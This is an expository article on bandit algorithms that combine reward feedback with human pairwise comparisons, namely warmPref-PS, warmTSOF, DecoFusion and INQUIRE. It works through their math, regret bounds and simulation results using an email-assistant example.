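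Deliberateness β determines how much a surprising comparison counts. With β = 10, a comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen option scores 0.1 higher than the other under ϑ, and 1.31 if it scores 0.1 lower. With β = 1, the losses are 0.64 and 0.74, so the comparison has little influence. With β = 0, they are equal and comparisons have no effect.

Knowledgeability λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes differences between θ and ϑ. If they differ by 0.1 in one weight, the loss rises by 50 when λ = 100 but only by 0.5 when λ = 10. A large λ therefore makes the comparisons act almost directly on θ. When λ is small, ϑ can fit the rater's votes while θ follows the live rewards, which is what should happen if earlier users had different tastes from the current user.

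The balance between rewards and comparisons also depends on σ, the noise in the rewards. In this form, the first loss has the right weight only if σ is 1. If a user's scores have a noise of 0.3, a designer should divide the first loss by 0.3², or 0.09, which makes each reward count about 11 times as much.

### Why adding noise imitates posterior sampling

Minimizing the loss gives a single best estimate of θ. A learner that always acted on this estimate would explore too little, because a single estimate does not account for uncertainty about θ. warmPref-PS therefore alters the data at random before each round and minimizes the resulting loss.

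In a simple case this reproduces posterior sampling exactly. Take one unknown value, with a prior of mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $s$, and $n$ rewards with a noise of 1. The loss is smallest at

$$\hat v = \frac{\sum_i R_i + \mu_0/s^2}{n + 1/s^2}$$

which is the mean of the posterior. Now add an independent random number with standard deviation 1 to each reward, and one with standard deviation $s$ to $\mu_0$. The minimum shifts by a random amount, with variance

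$$\frac{n + 1/s^2}{(n + 1/s^2)^2} = \frac{1}{n + 1/s^2}$$

This is the variance of the posterior, so each altered minimum is a draw from the posterior. With $s$ = 1, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.5 after three rewards and 0.1 after 99. The spread narrows because fresh noise changes an average of many rewards less than an average of a few.

In each round, warmPref-PS flips a coin for each old comparison to decide whether to leave it out, because a comparison has no size to which the learner could add noise. The estimate hardly changes between rounds where many comparisons agree, but a conclusion supported by only one comparison appears in some rounds and not in others, so the learner tries different options.

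This part is only an approximation, and the choice of weights biases it. A typical draw leaves out half the comparisons, so comparisons count half as much, relative to the rewards and the prior, as they do in the original loss. Doubling the weight of each remaining comparison would correct this.

The altered loss is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum, and solving it takes no longer when there are more options. If β is unknown, the loss is no longer convex, so Agnihotri and colleagues first estimate β separately.

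### What the theory promises

The regret bound for warmPref-PS falls as the old dataset grows and as its rater becomes more competent. In the limit of a very large dataset from a nearly perfect rater, the bound grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round becomes negligible.

The proof relies on a shortlist that probably includes the best option. It contains every option that won at least one old comparison, plus any that were never compared. The bound requires this shortlist to shrink as the data improve, but it doesn't. If a perfect rater has compared all pairs among ten options, every option except the worst has won at least once, so the shortlist has nine members. The conclusion is still plausible, since a learner with those answers would know the full order and could use the best option from the first round. But the formula isn't a reliable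 guide to how much a particular dataset would save.

A separate theorem gives a dataset size large enough to identify the best option from comparisons alone. For ten options, a rater with β = 10, a smallest gap of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, that size is about 17,000 comparisons, while the simulations used 20. With a perfect rater, the theorem still gives 4,600, although a few hundred random comparisons would almost certainly cover all 45 pairs.

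### How much the old comparisons saved

Agnihotri and colleagues tested warmPref-PS on synthetic data, usually with ten options, four features, 100 rounds and a rater with β = 10 and λ = 100. They averaged most results over five runs. The following table shows total regret for different numbers of features and degrees of similarity between options. PS (posterior sampling) and LinTS, another version of Thompson sampling, ignore the old comparisons. Naive-PS, a simpler learner, uses them.

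| Features, correlation between options | PS | LinTS | naive-PS | warmPref-PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, low (0.1) | 58.2 | 53.2 | 39.2 | 32.7 |
| 2, high (0.8) | 61.4 | 56.3 | 40.3 | 34.0 |
| 5, low (0.1) | 60.4 | 55.7 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| 5, high (0.8) | 64.2 | 59.6 | 41.6 | 34.8 |

warmPref-PS had about 45% less regret than PS in every row. About three quarters of that saving also went to naive-PS, so having the comparisons mattered more than using them in the best way.

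In another test, five comparisons from a "mediocre" rater with β = 5 reduced regret by 25% to 50%. The rater was better than "mediocre" suggests. PS lost about 0.6 per round on average, and a rater with β = 5 picks the better of two options that far apart 95% of the time. The rewards may also have been poor evidence. If their noise was 1, the value assumed in the loss, one of these comparisons carries as much information as 25 rewards when the options are nearly tied, and as much as four or five when they differ by 0.6. With a reward noise of 0.3, a comparison near a tie would carry only as much information as about two rewards, and the reduction in regret would probably be smaller.

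The learner also beat the other methods when its assumptions about the rater were wrong. It did so when the rater always chose the option that looked better instead of following the Bradley–Terry model. When the researchers gave it a wrong β or λ, its regret rose with the size of the error but stayed below that of the other methods.

But the test of λ did not include a poorly informed rater, which is the most dangerous case. The rater's true λ was 1,000, so each of the rater's weights was off by only about 0.001, and trusting such a rater too much does almost no harm. Trusting a poorly informed rater too much can greatly slow learning. Suppose many old comparisons have given the learner a precise but mistaken idea of one weight, and each live reward measures that weight with a noise of 0.3. The learner needs nine rewards to halve the mistake if it correctly assumes λ = 10, but 900 if it wrongly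 assumes λ = 100. For an assistant with 100 emails to write, underestimating λ is much safer than overestimating it, because at worst it wastes the old data.

### Buying more comparisons along the way

warmTSOF works like warmPref-PS but can also pay $c$ for a new comparison from the same rater. Every round follows the same steps:

1. The learner alters the data at random and minimizes the loss, which gives one draw of θ.
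2. It ranks the options by their values under that draw and takes the top two.
3. It calculates a threshold from the price, the data so far, the round number, λ and β.
4. If the drawn values of the top two differ by less than the threshold, it asks the rater to compare them. It adds the answer to its data, minimizes the loss again and chooses the option that is best under the new estimate.
5. Otherwise, it chooses the option at the top of its first ranking and doesn't ask.
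6. It uses its choice and receives the reward, minus $c$ if it asked.

The learner doesn't have to choose the winner of the comparison in step 4, because the answer changes the weights and a third option may now look best. In step 6, the learner stores the reward without subtracting the penalty for asking, since otherwise it would undervalue the options it asked about.

The idea comes from Top-Two Thompson Sampling, a method for finding the best option by concentrating on the two leading candidates. Agnihotri and colleagues say the learner is meant to ask when the top two expected rewards are close, but step 4 compares values from a single random draw, so whether it asks depends partly on chance.

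A fixed threshold would also make the learner ask for feedback least often when it is most uncertain. Suppose two options look equally good on average and the threshold is 0.05. If the learner's uncertainty about the gap has a standard deviation of 1, the drawn values differ by less than 0.05 only 4% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1 this happens 38% of the time, and with 0.01 almost always, so the learner would keep asking even once it was sure that the choice hardly mattered. The threshold therefore has to shrink as the learner becomes more certain.

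Agnihotri and colleagues tested warmTSOF with ten options, four features, 20 old comparisons and a rater with β = 10 and λ = 10. They varied the price of a comparison, averaged the results over 100 runs of 300 rounds, and compared the algorithm with Thompson sampling with and without the old data. They call the results preliminary and leave the theory to later work. They do not specify the function that turns price and competence into a threshold, but say that analysis will determine it. Agnihotri's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, repeats the algorithm and also leaves the function unspecified. Anyone who wants to use warmTSOF therefore has to supply this function, which determines when a comparison is worth its price.

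### A threshold that responds to price and competence

The value of a single comparison offers one way to fill the gap. The threshold below is an illustration and not part of warmTSOF. Suppose the top two options differ by one unit in a single feature, the learner estimates the leader's advantage as $m$ with a standard deviation of $s$, and the answer will matter for $h$ more rounds. The threshold ε is the largest $m$ for which

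$$h\left[\frac{s^2}{v}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{v}\right) - m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{v}\right)\right] \ge c, \qquad v^2 = s^2 + \left(\frac{1.7}{\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{\lambda^2}$$

Both parts of competence enter through $v$. For a single answer, the learner can't distinguish a slip from a mistaken belief, so the two simply add to the noise. With $s$ = 0.1 and 50 emails for which the answer matters, the thresholds are:

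| Rater | Price 0.1 | Price 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and well informed (β = 50, λ = 50) | 0.146 | 0.079 |
| Less careful, less informed (β = 10, λ = 10) | 0.036 | 0.017 |

If short replies currently lead formal ones by 0.05, the assistant should ask the first rater at either price and the second, weaker rater at neither. In this example, competence matters more than price. Making answers five times as expensive roughly halves the threshold for asking, while switching to the weaker rater divides it by at least four. Even if the weaker rater worked for free, a single answer could change the assistant's choice only when the lead was below 0.042.

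The threshold also falls, as it should, when the learner becomes more certain. If $s$ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, the first rater's threshold at the lower price drops from 0.146 to 0.003.

warmTSOF already has the machinery to apply this rule. Instead of relying on one draw, the learner could repeat the first step 50 times, use the average gap between the two leading options as $m$, and use the spread of the gaps as $s$.

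The hardest quantity to choose is $h$, because the assistant keeps receiving scores without asking for them. If it is unsure only about the style it already uses, nine scores with a noise of 0.3 halve the variance, so a comparison soon stops being useful and $h$ should be small. If it is unsure about a style it isn't using, those scores provide little information about that style, and $h$ can be close to the number of emails left.

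Two further simplifications make the formula's threshold inaccurate. The threshold is too low when several answers together would change the choice. The formula also raises it too much by treating the rater's mistaken beliefs as new noise, although the old comparisons contain the same mistakes.

### When both answers arrive in every round

warmPref-PS can pool rewards and comparisons because it assumes that both depend on one set of weights. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits*, assume much less. In their model, the option with the higher average reward wins more than half of its comparisons, but the size of one gap says nothing about the size of the other. The learner therefore can't convert votes into rewards. It can only combine conclusions, such as that a certain option isn't the best.

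In each round, the learner picks one option and sees its reward, and also picks a pair and sees which of the two wins. Both choices can cause regret. For the reward, regret is the usual gap in average reward. For the pair, it is the average of the two options' comparison gaps, where an option's comparison gap is the best option's chance of beating it minus one half. A weight α between 0 and 1 combines them:

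$$\text{total regret} = \alpha \times \text{reward regret} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{comparison regret}$$

To rule out an inferior option, the learner needs an amount of evidence that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, $T$. It can collect this evidence from rewards, comparisons or both. Wang and colleagues show that a mixture is never cheaper than the better of the two kinds alone, because cost and evidence both grow in proportion to the number of answers. If the best option is also the most informative opponent, the lowest possible regret from each inferior option is, apart from constants,

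$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{\text{reward gap}},\; \frac{1-\alpha}{\text{comparison gap}}\right\} \times \ln T$$

The gaps are in the denominator because halving a gap quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it but only halves the regret from each answer.

For example, an option might have a reward gap of 0.2 and a comparison gap of 0.1, which means the best option beats it 60% of the time. At α = 0.5, the weighted regret from ruling it out is 2.5 using rewards and 5 using comparisons, so the learner should use rewards. At α = 0.8, reward regret counts more heavily, so the values become 4 and 2, and comparisons are better. The two are equal at α = 2/3.

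The better kind of feedback can also differ from option to option. Suppose a second inferior option has a reward gap of 0.05 and a comparison gap of 0.2. At α = 0.5, this option adds 10 to the total loss if the learner uses rewards and 2.5 if it uses comparisons. For both options together, the loss is 12.5 with only rewards, 7.5 with only comparisons, and 5 with rewards for the first option and comparisons for the second. But the learner doesn't know the gaps beforehand, so it has to discover which kind of feedback suits each option while it learns.

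### Two ways to combine the evidence

ElimFusion, the simpler of the two algorithms, keeps one list of options for both kinds of feedback. It collects rewards equally often for each option on the list and comparisons equally often for each pair. It removes an option as soon as either the rewards or the comparisons show with enough confidence that another option is better. An option ruled out by rewards is therefore no longer used in comparisons.

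The even spread puts comparisons at a disadvantage because there are many more pairs of options than individual options. In the regret guarantee, comparisons help with an option only if its comparison gap is more than about $\sqrt{K}$ times its reward gap, where $K$ is the number of options. For ten options, $\sqrt{K}$ is about 3.2. ElimFusion also ignores α when it decides what to try.

DecoFusion explores with only one kind of answer per round. It picks an option that still needs evidence and decides at random whether to test it through a reward or a comparison. It uses the other slot for its current favourite. If it is testing through a reward, it compares the favourite with itself, which causes no regret if the favourite really is the best option. The chance of testing through a comparison is

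$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

This is 50% at α = 0.5 and 94% at α = 0.8. The learner stops testing an option once either kind of feedback has provided enough evidence against it, so the learner never has to decide in advance which kind suits which option.

With early stopping, an option that comparisons ruled out quickly may have only a few rewards, and a lucky score could make it look like the best option. DecoFusion therefore looks for the highest average reward only among options that the comparisons haven't ruled out. Likewise, it looks for the winner of the comparisons only among options that the rewards haven't ruled out.

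DecoFusion's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor if the best option is the most informative opponent. In the example with gaps of 0.2 and 0.1, the leading terms of the two formulas differ by a factor of about 1.5 at both α = 0.5 and α = 0.8.

If α is 0, reward regret doesn't count, so the learner can explore through rewards and use the option it currently estimates to be best for comparisons. Its total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. The same is true at α = 1, where comparison regret doesn't count and the learner can explore through comparisons instead. ElimFusion's regret keeps growing in both cases because it explores through both kinds of feedback, regardless of how much each adds to total regret.

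In the main simulation, 16 options had average rewards from 0.10 to 0.86, and the best option beat the others between 54% and 98% of the time. With α = 0.5, 200,000 rounds and 100 repetitions, ElimFusion had 81% less regret than the same method with separate candidate lists. DecoFusion's regret was about 1/41 of ElimFusion's. Much of the difference between these two is due to the inefficiency of elimination, since even a pair of better algorithms that shared no information had less regret than ElimFusion.

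The simulation also doesn't test whether DecoFusion can choose the better kind of feedback for each option, because rewards were the more efficient source for all 15 inferior options, according to the lower bound. A learner that knew this in advance could have done at least as well by exploring only through rewards.

DecoFusion also suits long runs better than short ones. It begins by comparing the pairs one after another, which takes $K(K-1)$ rounds. With ten kinds of reply, that uses 90 of the assistant's 100 emails.

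### Why α is not a price

The weight α sets how much each kind of bad choice matters, but it doesn't account for the effort of answering. Both kinds of feedback arrive in every round, so neither algorithm decides whether to ask. When DecoFusion compares the option it rates best with itself, the regret is zero, even though a person would still have to answer a pointless question.

Adding a price can reverse the choice between the two kinds. Ruling out an option takes a number of answers proportional to one over the square of its gap, and each answer would now cost its regret plus a price:

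$$\text{cost of ruling out an option} \;\propto\; \frac{\text{weight} \times \text{gap} + \text{price}}{\text{gap}^2}$$

At α = 0.8, when answers are free, exploring an option with a reward gap of 0.2 and a comparison gap of 0.1 adds 4 to regret through rewards and 2 through comparisons. If each exploratory answer costs 0.1, the totals rise to 6.5 and 12, and rewards are better at any price above 0.027. Comparisons need four times as many answers here, but each bad comparison causes almost no regret, so the extra answers matter much only when someone has to be paid for them.

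### Choosing the kind of question

A learner can choose its next question by weighing how much information each possible question would bring against a penalty for asking it. INQUIRE, an algorithm that Tesca Fitzgerald and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this for robots that can request a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no verdict on one attempt. It finds the most informative question of each kind, divides its information gain by the penalty the designer has set for that kind, and asks the question with the highest result. The preferred kind can change as the robot learns or as its surroundings change.

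The same calculation works for the email assistant. Suppose it knows the value of formal replies, is unsure about short ones by 0.1, and has a user with β = 10 whose ratings have a noise of 0.3. The information from one answer is:

| Estimated lead of short replies | One comparison | One rating of a short reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 bits | 0.076 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.078 bits | 0.076 bits |

If a comparison and a rating take equal effort, the assistant should ask for a comparison when the styles look equally good. Once one style leads by 0.2, it has little reason to prefer either kind of feedback. If a comparison takes twice as much effort because the human has to read two replies, it yields 0.068 bits per unit of effort when the styles are tied, and a rating is better in both rows.

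The learner can choose between kinds of question by dividing the information each could reveal by its cost. This ratio can't determine when to stop asking, because it is positive for any question that could still reveal information. The learner therefore needs a second rule, in units of reward, to decide whether the best available question is worth asking.
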